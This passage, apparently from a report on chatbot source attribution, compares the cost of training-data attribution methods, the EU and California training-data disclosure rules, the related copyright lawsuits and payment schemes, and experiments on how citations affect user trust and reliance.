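| AdamW-influence, sample of weights | 0.76, 28 seconds | 0.64, 1.7 minutes | 0.63, 2.8 minutes |
| EK-FAC (dattri-LLM) | 0.66, 17 seconds | 0.43, 7.5 minutes | 0.40, 57 minutes |
| EK-FAC (Quirke and colleagues' library) | 0.68, 2.9 minutes | 0.43, 76 minutes | Out of memory |
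| TrackStar | 0.52, 34 seconds | 0.33, 4.8 minutes | 0.37, 6.1 minutes |

AdamW-influence follows the training run as MAGIC does, but this version tracks only a random sample of the weights. It had the best combination of speed and accuracy on the two larger models. The two versions of EK-FAC were about equally accurate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but one was ten times as fast, so a method's slowness may be due as much to the software as to the method itself.

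However, each model trained in 16 steps on only 512 passages of 128 tokens, which together are about as long as a short novel. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that the compute required by every gradient method it tested grew roughly in proportion to the number of documents.

In a separate speed test, dattri-LLM's EK-FAC with heavy compression processed about 43,000 tokens a second for a 7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. At that rate, a full-scale pass over 15 trillion tokens would take 11 years on the same four GPUs, or about four days on 4,000. The next batch of questions would need another pass.

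MAGIC takes even more computing time, since it has to go back through the whole training run for every question. Storage is less of an obstacle. In a version by Quirke and colleagues, the number of saved copies of the model grows with the square root of the number of training steps, so a million steps would require about a thousand copies. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each copy would take up about 84 gigabytes, including the optimizer's two running averages for each weight. The total would be around 84 terabytes, less than TrackStar's index for a much smaller training set.

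### Rerunning the model without a source

Removal tests on retrieved pages need no index and no training data, and the compute they take doesn't depend on how much text the model trained on. If an answer cites four pages, removing each one in turn means running the model four more times. Anyone who can edit the prompt can run these tests, even on a closed model.

ContextCite uses more runs but doesn't generate new answers. Suppose the retrieved pages contain 10,000 tokens and the answer contains 458. Each of the 32 altered versions keeps about half of the retrieved text, so the model processes about 175,000 tokens in total, 17 times as many as for the original answer. It can process all 32 versions at the same time, so the user might not wait long. But the method needs the probability of each word in the answer, which some companies don't reveal.

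When a model is trained to report what it relied on, as in CREDIT, most of the extra computation happens during training, because the report adds only a line to each answer.

### Ways to share the cost

Batching greatly reduces the compute that gradient methods need per question. If a developer used the larger Apertus index for a million questions in batches of 1,000, the 400 GPU-hours of indexing would average 1.4 GPU-seconds per question, and scoring would add less than a second. That would be practical for many uses where people can wait for a batch to fill and run, such as a lab studying its own model, but someone in the middle of a conversation usually can't wait that long.

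A developer could also cache the list of sources for a common question and show it whenever the model gives the same answer. However, chatbots often word their answers differently each time, and a new wording has a new gradient. Stored gradients are also specific to one version of the model, so the developer has to recompute them after each update. An index of the text remains usable until the training data changes.

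Another way to save computation is to collect the gradients during training, which computes them anyway. Nautiyal (2026) did this in *Traceprop* for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small sets of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Recording compressed gradients added 2.6% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% to that of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. LoRA gradients also take far less storage than those of the full model. Nautiyal did not test it on pretraining, where storage would still be a problem.

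Most of these savings are greatest for fine-tuning data, because there is much less of it than pretraining data. Tracing fine-tuning data makes sense for explaining why a chatbot refused a request or adopted a certain tone. It is less useful for finding where the model learned the moon's diameter, since Chang and colleagues point to significant evidence that much of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

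### Every answer, on request or in an audit

The table puts the methods side by side for a training set of 15 trillion tokens. All the figures in it are extrapolations.

| Method | One-time work | Storage | Work for each question | Access needed | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to retrieved pages | None beyond the search engine's own index | None beyond the search engine's | A few extra tokens | A model and a search engine | Every answer |
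| Corpus matching | Days on one server | About 105 terabytes | Seconds, without a GPU | The training text | Every answer |
| Projected gradients (TrackStar, LoRIF) | About as much computing as another pass of training | 3 to 11 petabytes | Minutes to read the index, shared by a batch | Weights and training text | On request for fine-tuning data, in an audit for pretraining data |
| EK-FAC | Fitting the curvature tables | Little beyond the weights and text | A new pass over the training text, shared by a batch | Weights and training text | Audit |
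| Unrolling (MAGIC) | Saving copies of the model during training | Tens of terabytes or more | A backward pass through the whole training run | The complete training run | Audit of short fine-tuning runs |
| Removal tests | None | None | Four to 32 more runs of the model | The prompt, and for ContextCite the word probabilities | On request |

Corpus matching already runs on a public chat site, though only when the user presses a button. A company with many more users would need more servers and faster disks, but each answer would still take only seconds of ordinary computing. Removal tests are also technically possible for every answer, but they would multiply the computing each one needs, and most users would never look at the results. It therefore seems better to run them only when a user presses a button beside the citation.

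So only the methods that don't measure influence could run on every answer. But a developer could find out how often its citations are misleading by testing a sample. Removal tests on 1,000 randomly chosen answers would be enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, how often an answer changes when the cited pages are missing. The developer could publish that figure next to the citations, though users still wouldn't know whether a particular page shaped a particular answer.

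## Training data records and what the law requires

A developer can disclose a model's sources by publishing provenance records, which list the training data's origins, makers and terms of use, and this doesn't require analyzing the model's answers. Lawmakers have so far asked for this kind of disclosure.

### What provenance records contain

Several teams often handle a dataset before a developer trains on it. Suppose one team collects recipes from a cooking site, a second rewrites them as questions and answers, and a third bundles the result with fifty other datasets under a license that allows any use. A developer who reads only the bundle's license will think it permits any use of the recipes, even if the cooking site forbids commercial copying.

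*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an effort to trace the histories of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used fine-tuning collections. Legal and AI experts worked out each dataset's sources, license and conditions of use. The project's Data Provenance Explorer lets developers filter the datasets by these properties and generates a Data Provenance Card, a summary they can publish with their own work.

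The auditors found that more than 70% of licenses were missing on popular dataset-hosting sites, and that the error rate was above 50%. A developer could therefore copy every license label and still publish a record that was mostly blank or wrong.

A record of the training data is the same for every answer, so even a perfect one can't show which item shaped a particular answer. It can only rule out sources that weren't in the training data, either as originals or as copies. The other methods also start from these records, because nobody can search or score training text without knowing what it was. Wührl and colleagues therefore treat attribution to datasets as a prerequisite for attribution to individual documents.

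### How the trail to an author breaks

Copying is the most common reason a training data record doesn't lead back to the person who wrote a text. People repost poems on forums, news sites republish agency stories, and the copy may not include the author's name. A record that lists the forum is accurate, but it doesn't identify the poet. Wührl and colleagues also describe "data laundering", in which a company makes commercial use of data that researchers collected through a nonprofit. The company's record then lists the nonprofit's dataset rather than the people who wrote the text.

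Tracing sources takes an extra step when the training text was written by another model. Developers often train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation when the aim is to pass on the other model's abilities. If model A was trained on a novelist's books, and a developer then trained model B on stories written by A, the record for B would list A as the source. A reader would then have to find A's record, which would probably list a large book collection without the novelist's name.

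Influence scores have the same problem. A score for one of B's answers might correctly point to a story that A wrote, but finding the human text that shaped that story would require a second trace, through A's training data. If each trace found the right text half the time, and their errors were independent, both would succeed only a quarter of the time. B's developer also may not have A's weights or training text.

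### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots. Article 53(1)(d) requires their developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form applies to free and open-source models too, and covers every stage of training from pretraining to fine-tuning.

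The main purpose of the summaries is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The Commission also expects the summaries to help researchers, companies that build on the models, and people whose personal data developers have collected. The amount of detail depends on where the data came from.

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
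| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether such licenses exist, and for which media (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer crawled | The crawlers' names, the dates, a description of the content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data from users | Whether the developer used it, and which products it came from |
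| Text or media generated by AI | The names of any models on the market that produced it, and information about any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, so a developer never has to name more than 33 large public text datasets. Small companies can list fewer domains, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

Because the list names domains rather than individual works, someone who posted a short story on a large fan-fiction site might find the site listed but couldn't tell whether the developer had used the story. If the story was on a small personal site, the domain probably wouldn't appear. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

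The list also leaves out pages that the developer got from someone else's crawl. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes large snapshots of the web, and the template counts these as public datasets. A developer that gets a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl therefore only has to name and link the dataset, though it might have had to list the newspaper's domain if it had collected the articles itself.

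Quantities are also vague. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range. Open Future, an organization whose proposals influenced the template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges instead of exact sizes and proportions.

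Most important for users, the mandatory part of the summary excludes pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless the model also learns from them. The Commission excludes them because Article 53 mentions only training. In a footnote, it concedes that retrieved text may significantly influence the output, and it invites developers to disclose it voluntarily. Developers can therefore leave out the sources they could most easily identify for each answer.

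### Enforcement and the summaries so far

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the AI Omnibus amendments postponed rules for certain high-risk systems, but enforcement of the training summaries went ahead.

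The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the summary form properly, but not whether a particular work was in the training data. A novelist who suspects that a summary omits a pirated book collection can complain, but would need other evidence to prove the omission.

Compliance began slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. It scored each of the five documents on up to 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4's document got 33% and 25%. In response to the form's question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

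By August 7, days after enforcement began, developers had published 39 summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that they were hard to find and mostly vague. Many developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Although the template calls for the top domains, no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled.

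The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That week the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright compliance.

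The number of summaries has since doubled. In early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The tracker gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. Pleias, a French developer that trains small models on openly licensed and public-domain text, received an A+ for both.

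These grades measure how well a developer completed the form, so a summary can earn a high grade while disclosing little about the training data. The image model Bria 3.2 earned an A for usefulness partly because its developer used only licensed data, about which the template asks very little. Outsiders also cannot compare most summaries with the actual training data, so an inaccurate summary could still score well if it were clear and complete.

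### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. It covers free and paid systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Developers must provide a high-level summary of their datasets and disclose the datasets' sources or owners, whether they bought or licensed them, and whether the datasets contain material protected by copyright, trademark or patent.

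The phrase "high-level summary" gives developers a lot of discretion over how much detail to disclose. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad descriptions without details of specific datasets. A photographer could learn from such a document that a model's training data includes copyrighted images, but not whether it includes the photographer's own.

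### AB 412 and the right to ask

A second California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners ask about their own works. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), in its last version of June 30, 2026, a developer would have had to put a request form on its website. The process had four steps:

1. The owner proves their identity and gives the registration numbers of one or more works.
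2. The developer searches its training datasets and records for exact or substantially similar copies, including cropped, resized or excerpted ones.
3. Within 30 days, the developer sends the owner a list of the works it found.
4. If the developer doesn't respond, the owner gives it 30 days' notice and can then sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

Each additional day of delay would have counted as a new violation, so a response 100 days late could have cost $100,000. The bill exempted several kinds of model, including those trained only on public datasets or only on data licensed for training.

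Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced California's AB 412, presented the bill as a right to know, stressing in a hearing transcript published by CalMatters that it "does not say whether or how models can be trained". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), an analysis for legislators, says the main argument for the bill is that owners can find out whether a model learned from a particular work only by suing, which few artists can afford. The Concept Art Association, a sponsor of the bill, argued that developers would benefit too, because they could reassure owners whose works they had not used and negotiate with the others.

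The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital civil liberties group, called the bill "effectively impossible" to comply with. In a letter about the May 28 version, it objected that nobody can search copyright registrations automatically on a large scale. Many photographs and articles are registered in groups, with little information about each item. A photo-sharing site may contain both registered and unregistered images, and an owner may register a work after the developer has checked. EFF also warned that small developers would struggle with work that large companies could afford. In its view, the courts were already handling the issue, with more than 100 US copyright cases pending against AI companies.

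The final version addressed part of this objection by requiring the owner to supply the registration numbers, so the developer would not have needed to work out who owned every photo in its data. Searching for altered copies would still have been hard, particularly since owners did not have to send a copy good enough to train on. For text, the request seems feasible because OLMoTrace can search trillions of tokens for exact phrases in seconds.

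Opponents also argued that federal copyright law overrides the bill. The Judiciary Committee's analysts thought the bill avoided the Copyright Act's explicit ban on state rights equivalent to copyright, because it gave owners information but no control over training. They were less sure whether a court would find that the bill obstructed the Act's wider purpose.

The California Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. On August 3 the Senate Appropriations Committee moved it to the suspense file, a holding list for bills with significant costs. Ten days later the committee held it there, which ended its chances for the session.

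### Who learns what

The table compares the two laws and the failed bill.

| Rule | Who gets the information | What they learn | Level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Anyone | Main datasets, top crawled domains and general descriptions | Dataset or website | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Anyone | A high-level summary of the datasets | Dataset | In force since January 2026 |
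| California's AB 412 | A copyright owner who asks | Which of the owner's registered works were in the training data | Work | Failed in August 2026 |

None of these rules requires a developer to tell users which sources shaped an answer, or even to provide citations. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to inform chatbot users that they are interacting with an AI. Developers must also label certain AI-generated images, audio and video. OpenAI, for example, attaches "content provenance" signals to its images. These identify an image as coming from OpenAI's systems but do not list the pictures its model learned from.

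So the developers of today's chatbots display sources by choice. A developer could remove every link without breaking any of these disclosure rules, although publishers might then bring other legal claims against it.

### What the lawsuits turn on

In court, plaintiffs have to connect particular works to a particular model or answer, and they have found this easiest when a model repeats a work. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It held that the models contained copies of them, and that both these copies and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. OpenAI could appeal the decision.

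GEMA didn't need influence scores or training records to connect the lyrics with the answers, because the output was enough evidence. But such proof works only for memorized text. A songwriter whose work had just influenced how the model rhymes would have no such output to show a court.

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot that drew on the publisher's news articles, and the case has reached the EU's Court of Justice. The court's adviser gave a view in November 2026, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. But Szpunar presumes that the chatbot used the articles to answer questions, and classifies retrieval as an online use of a press publication, which brings it under a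 right that EU law gives publishers. Whether the temporary copies made during retrieval need permission depends on the circumstances. The opinion is advisory, so the judges can reject it.

The opinion illustrates how much easier it is to trace retrieved pages than training data. A publisher can often tell from an answer that a chatbot fetched its article, but has little chance of showing what a closed model learned from it.

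Other plaintiffs have focused on missing credit. US law forbids people from removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or the terms of use, if they know or should know that this will help conceal or enable infringement. Two news publishers, The Intercept and Raw Story, accused OpenAI of stripping such details from articles before training. Federal judges in New York let part of The Intercept's claim proceed but dismissed Raw Story's in 2024 because Raw Story had not shown concrete harm. The judge in the Raw Story case thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of the publisher's articles, given how much other text it had been trained on. wikiHow has also sued OpenAI over the removal of copyright information. Removing this information matters for attribution because a model trained on an article without its byline is less likely to learn who wrote it.

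The largest sum so far came from a dispute over where training data came from. A group of authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use, and so needed no permission, but that acquiring pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. In May 2026 the court was still asking for more information about the agreement's terms.

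That case depended on which files the company had downloaded and from where, and nobody had to show that a book had changed any of Claude's answers. Accurate provenance records would settle such a dispute, which gives authors a reason to want them and some companies a reason not to publish them.

### Why developers keep their sources secret

Developers' first reason for limiting disclosure is competition. Many companies can obtain the same chips and use similar model designs, so the choice and preparation of training data accounts for much of the difference between models. The Commission partly accepts this argument, and its template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources or how they filter them. Opponents of AB 412 also said the bill would expose proprietary and sensitive information.

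The second reason is the risk of lawsuits. Under US law, someone who independently writes the same words as an earlier author does not infringe that author's copyright. A plaintiff must therefore show that the defendant copied the work, often by proving that the defendant had access to it. A chatbot that displayed the training document behind an answer would give the plaintiff proof of access. A more accurate display would provide stronger evidence, so a developer with dozens of cases pending has a legal incentive not to build this feature.

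Attribution could also help plaintiffs show financial harm. In 2025, a judge ruled that Meta's training on 13 authors' books was fair use, largely because they had offered no meaningful evidence that the model's output would damage the market for their books. The judge suggested that the market for news articles might be even more vulnerable to competition from AI. A newspaper might have a stronger case if it could show how often a chatbot's answers depended on its reporting.

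An inaccurate display could list works that the model never used and invite baseless claims. The Concept Art Association is right that good records could clear a developer of such claims, but only a developer that had respected owners' rights could count on that. For others, secrecy is probably safer unless a law or a court requires disclosure. Wührl and colleagues observe that non-disclosure underlies creators' protests about both training and retrieval, because people can't exercise rights over a use they don't know about.

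### The case for credit

Authors want attribution for several reasons, and each needs a different amount of accuracy. In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a post for Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind widely used open licenses, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) list providing evidence for a claim, respecting other people's work, and helping visitors and money reach the source. They reject the argument that the way AI works makes missing credit unavoidable, and point out that retrieval already lets a system attach its claims to specific pages.

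Hardinges and Bejan's evidence is mostly about whether linked pages support a chatbot's answers. A link to a page that backs up an answer gives the page's author some credit, even if the model answered from memory. They accept this broad kind of attribution and think "enough and improving" is a reasonable standard, but they want more detail. Creative Commons recommends giving a work's title, author, source and license, while most chatbots show little more than a title and a website.

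In a framework from February 2026, Wührl and colleagues separate the social rewards of creative work from the financial ones. A travel blogger who wants to be known as an expert needs readers to see their name, which an anonymous payment does not achieve. A writer who mainly wants income may be content with a blanket license, under which a company pays a fee for a whole catalog. Such a license requires a record of what the catalog contains, but it does not require tracing answers to their sources. Because these interests conflict even within one profession, Wührl and colleagues leave it to creators, users and companies in each field to negotiate what attribution should achieve.

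A link may also do little for a website that depends on advertising, because readers have no reason to visit the page if the chatbot's summary is good enough. Wührl and colleagues cite reports that websites get fewer human visitors from chatbots than from ordinary search.

### Paying by attributed share

Some companies propose to divide money according to how much each source contributed. ProRata, a US company, runs an AI search service that shares half its revenue with publishers in proportion to their estimated contributions to its answers. In 2025 Stim, a Swedish music rights society, introduced a license for AI companies that requires software that traces which songs influenced a generated track.

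The arithmetic of such a scheme is simple. If an answer earns *R* for its sources, and source *i* has a score of *sᵢ*, its payment is:

payment to *i* = R × sᵢ / (sum of all the sources' scores)

It is difficult to decide what the scores should measure. In the earlier example, either page A or page B alone raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 95%. A scheme that paid for each page based on the effect of removing only that page would pay for neither, because the other page would keep the probability at 95%.

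Wührl and colleagues mention a proposal that instead uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The formula averages what each page adds over every possible order of the pages. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 75 percentage points, and the other adds nothing. Each page therefore gets 37.5 points, or half the money, which seems fair.

But suppose A's owner posts an identical copy on another site. Any one of the three pages is now enough on its own, so each gets 25 points, and A's owner collects two-thirds of the money without contributing anything new. A payment scheme would have to detect copies and determine who wrote the original, and provenance records tend to fail here. It would also have to estimate the scores, since calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of sources.

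### Whether current methods are accurate enough

Influence scores for training data are not accurate enough to support payments to individual authors. The ranking of the same text can change completely from one training run to the next, so an author's income could depend on the order in which a developer shuffled its data. Different types of method also disagree, which would give each party a financial reason to argue for the one that favored it.

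When payments cover millions of answers, random errors can cancel out, but systematic errors don't. A method that tends to favor short fragments or long documents will underpay the same people every time. Errors from a single training run also persist for as long as that model is in use.

The payments might be small in any case. If Ai2 divided $1 billion equally among the 3.2 billion documents in OLMoTrace's largest training set at launch, the payment would be about 31 cents per document, less than it would cost to find most of the owners. Paying the owners of large collections is more realistic. A developer could train small models with and without a newspaper's whole archive and measure the difference directly, instead of adding up thousands of unreliable scores. The result might not carry over to a much larger model, but the developer and the newspaper could at least check it.

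Payment for retrieved pages has a firmer basis, because the developer's logs record exactly which pages the model received, though not which of them it used. Paying by citation would reward whichever page the model linked, and Khan and Bhuyan's experiment suggests that a few copied words in a rival page can sometimes change which page gets linked. Paying for every page fetched would avoid this problem but would include some pages that contributed nothing. Publishers would still try to get their pages fetched more often, as they already do with search engines, but everyone could agree on what the payment was for.

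## How visible sources change what users believe and check

Links beside an answer can make people trust it more, lead them to open the pages, or help them tell whether it is right. Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate it, and source opening by recording clicks or, in some experiments, mouse hovers. They measure reliance by whether people accept the answer. Reliance is appropriate only if people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

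How users rate an answer doesn't always match whether they accept it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that links to sources made people rate wrong answers as better justified but accept fewer of them. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that links mislead people.

### Links and stated trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each participant saw zero, one or five numbered citations per answer. In one group, the citations were the top Google results for the finished answer, so these pages could not have shaped it.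 In another, they were links picked at random from other participants' questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant but small, at about a sixth of the typical spread (standard deviation) of the ratings. The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant.

The best-known result from this experiment is that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that citations in general raise trust. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points over no citations. Ding and colleagues did not test whether that smaller rise could be due to chance.

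The gap between valid and random citations is puzzling. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it to see the web address, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the other 90%, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one and should have had the same effect. Some of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the two groups of people, especially since the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as independent. The safest conclusion is that a bracketed number raises trust a little when people don't check the source.

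Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking may not have caused this, and the researchers favor the explanation that people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt. The researchers also expected people who discovered an irrelevant link to trust the next few answers less, but found no significant drop.

A much larger experiment found no significant difference in trust between chatbot answers shown with source icons and answers shown with no indicator of sources or confidence. In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw source icons under it, some saw a label or percentage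 for the chatbot's confidence, and some saw neither.

The two results are compatible if links have a small effect that depends on the setting. Participants in the first experiment asked about things they were curious about, while those in the second judged the answer to someone else's question from a screenshot and couldn't open its sources. Without that option, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the icons and labels no longer affected trust.

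### Comparing two answers

People may pay more attention to sources when they can compare an answer that has them with one that doesn't. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, gave crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant retrieved passages, while the weaker one came from the model's memory or covered only part of the topic. The workers then judged the same pair again, this time with a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to its source, or a note on how much of the topic the answer covered.

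Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing information about the answers' sources or coverage, and in 165 afterward. They switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 69 cases: 27 with statement-level links, 23 with a list of passages and 19 with a note on coverage. Łajewska and Balog describe source attribution as having the strongest effect, but these switches were slightly more common with statement-level links.

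Workers commented that sources had decided their choice on factual questions, where they could not otherwise verify a number. Some wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions", which seems sensible because no page can prove which Marvel film is best. The evidence for this distinction is free-text comments rather than a measured difference, and the researchers had mostly chosen factual questions for the two kinds of source display.

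The sample was also small, with only 21 workers, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The display added links to the better answer and a notice to the weaker one saying it had no traceable origin, so workers may have been reacting to that warning. The experiment also did not test whether seeing sources helps people spot falsehoods, since an answer from memory counted as weaker even if everything in it was true.

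Some users take a link to mean that the answer came from the linked page. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought that a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, a participant regarded a citation as a kind of explanation, because it implied that the information "came from this source". That implication would have been false for every Google link in the trust experiment.

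### How often people look at the sources

In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users in May 2025, Warren and colleagues found that about 95% checked answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. The most common methods were searching online and looking at the sources the chatbot provided.

Behavioral records suggest that people look at any particular source much less often. Kim and colleagues tracked clicks by 308 people, each of whom saw four answers with links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a comparison of several chatbots, people clicked or hovered over references less than 25% of the time on every system. The Pew Research Center analyzed Google searches that 900 US adults made during ordinary browsing in March 2025.

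| Source of the data | What counts as looking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation number | 10% of answers, and 42% of people at least once |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking at least one link | 26% of answers, and 39% of people at least once |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Using a reference in ChatGPT | About 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking |
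| Pew Research Center | Clicking a link inside a Google AI summary | 1% of visits to pages with a summary |

The experimental figures probably overstate how often people click source links in daily life. Kim and colleagues told participants to find the correct answer without searching the web themselves, so the links were their only way to check. Still, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, while 45 clicked in all four tasks that had them. The average click rate therefore combines a large group who never click with a small group who nearly always do.

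Someone searching for a shop's opening hours may have little reason to check a summary, so a low click rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless. Pew also found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one, so the summary seems to replace some reading as well as some checking.

More worryingly, people were no more likely to click on wrong answers than on right ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, they clicked on 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones when the answers came without an explanation, and 25.0% and 22.1% when they came with one. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* similarly reports that users remained satisfied, and often agreed without looking at the references, even on systems whose references were less accurate.

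### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment that is the most direct test of whether links improve reliance. They chose 12 factual questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant answered eight of them with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right on four and wrong on four. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance, with or without a paragraph of explanation and with or without three links. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

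| Theta's answer | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with an explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with an explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The increase for right answers was not significant by itself, so the evidence that links reduce acceptance of wrong answers is stronger.

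Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the rows with an explanation are closer to normal use. In those rows, adding links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about six percentage points, but people still accepted more than three-quarters of them.

Adding links reduced the number of wrong answers that people accepted, but it also raised their ratings of how well Theta had justified wrong answers. When there was no explanation, links raised this rating from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. The rise for right answers was larger, from 2.58 to 4.45.

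Most of the benefit probably came from people who opened the links, but the experiment can't prove this because participants chose whether to click. The next table shows how often they reached the correct answer.

| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links available | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links available, none clicked | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one link clicked | 81.7% | 37.0% |

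People who clicked on links did better, but 63% of those who clicked on a link beside a wrong answer still got the question wrong. The links were real and mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. In the preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They checked sources 30 times and still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer four of those times. A person can open a good page and miss the relevant sentence, or read it and not notice that it contradicts the answer.

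These percentages don't measure how often chatbot users accept errors in general, because the researchers picked questions that most people guess wrong. Wrong answers therefore seemed more plausible than right ones. This is why, with neither links nor an explanation, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong.

Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which also gave skeptical people an advantage. If nine in ten had been right and people had behaved the same way, they would have given the correct answer 69% of the time with links alone and 74% with links and an explanation. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 90% of the time. People might well behave differently with a more accurate system, but a display that makes them reject more answers may not help them when most answers are right.

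Kim and colleagues also warn that poor links might increase overreliance by making an answer look more trustworthy. This is a serious limitation because audits of commercial chatbots and AI summaries have found many citations that don't support the claim beside them. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a realistic mix of good and bad citations.

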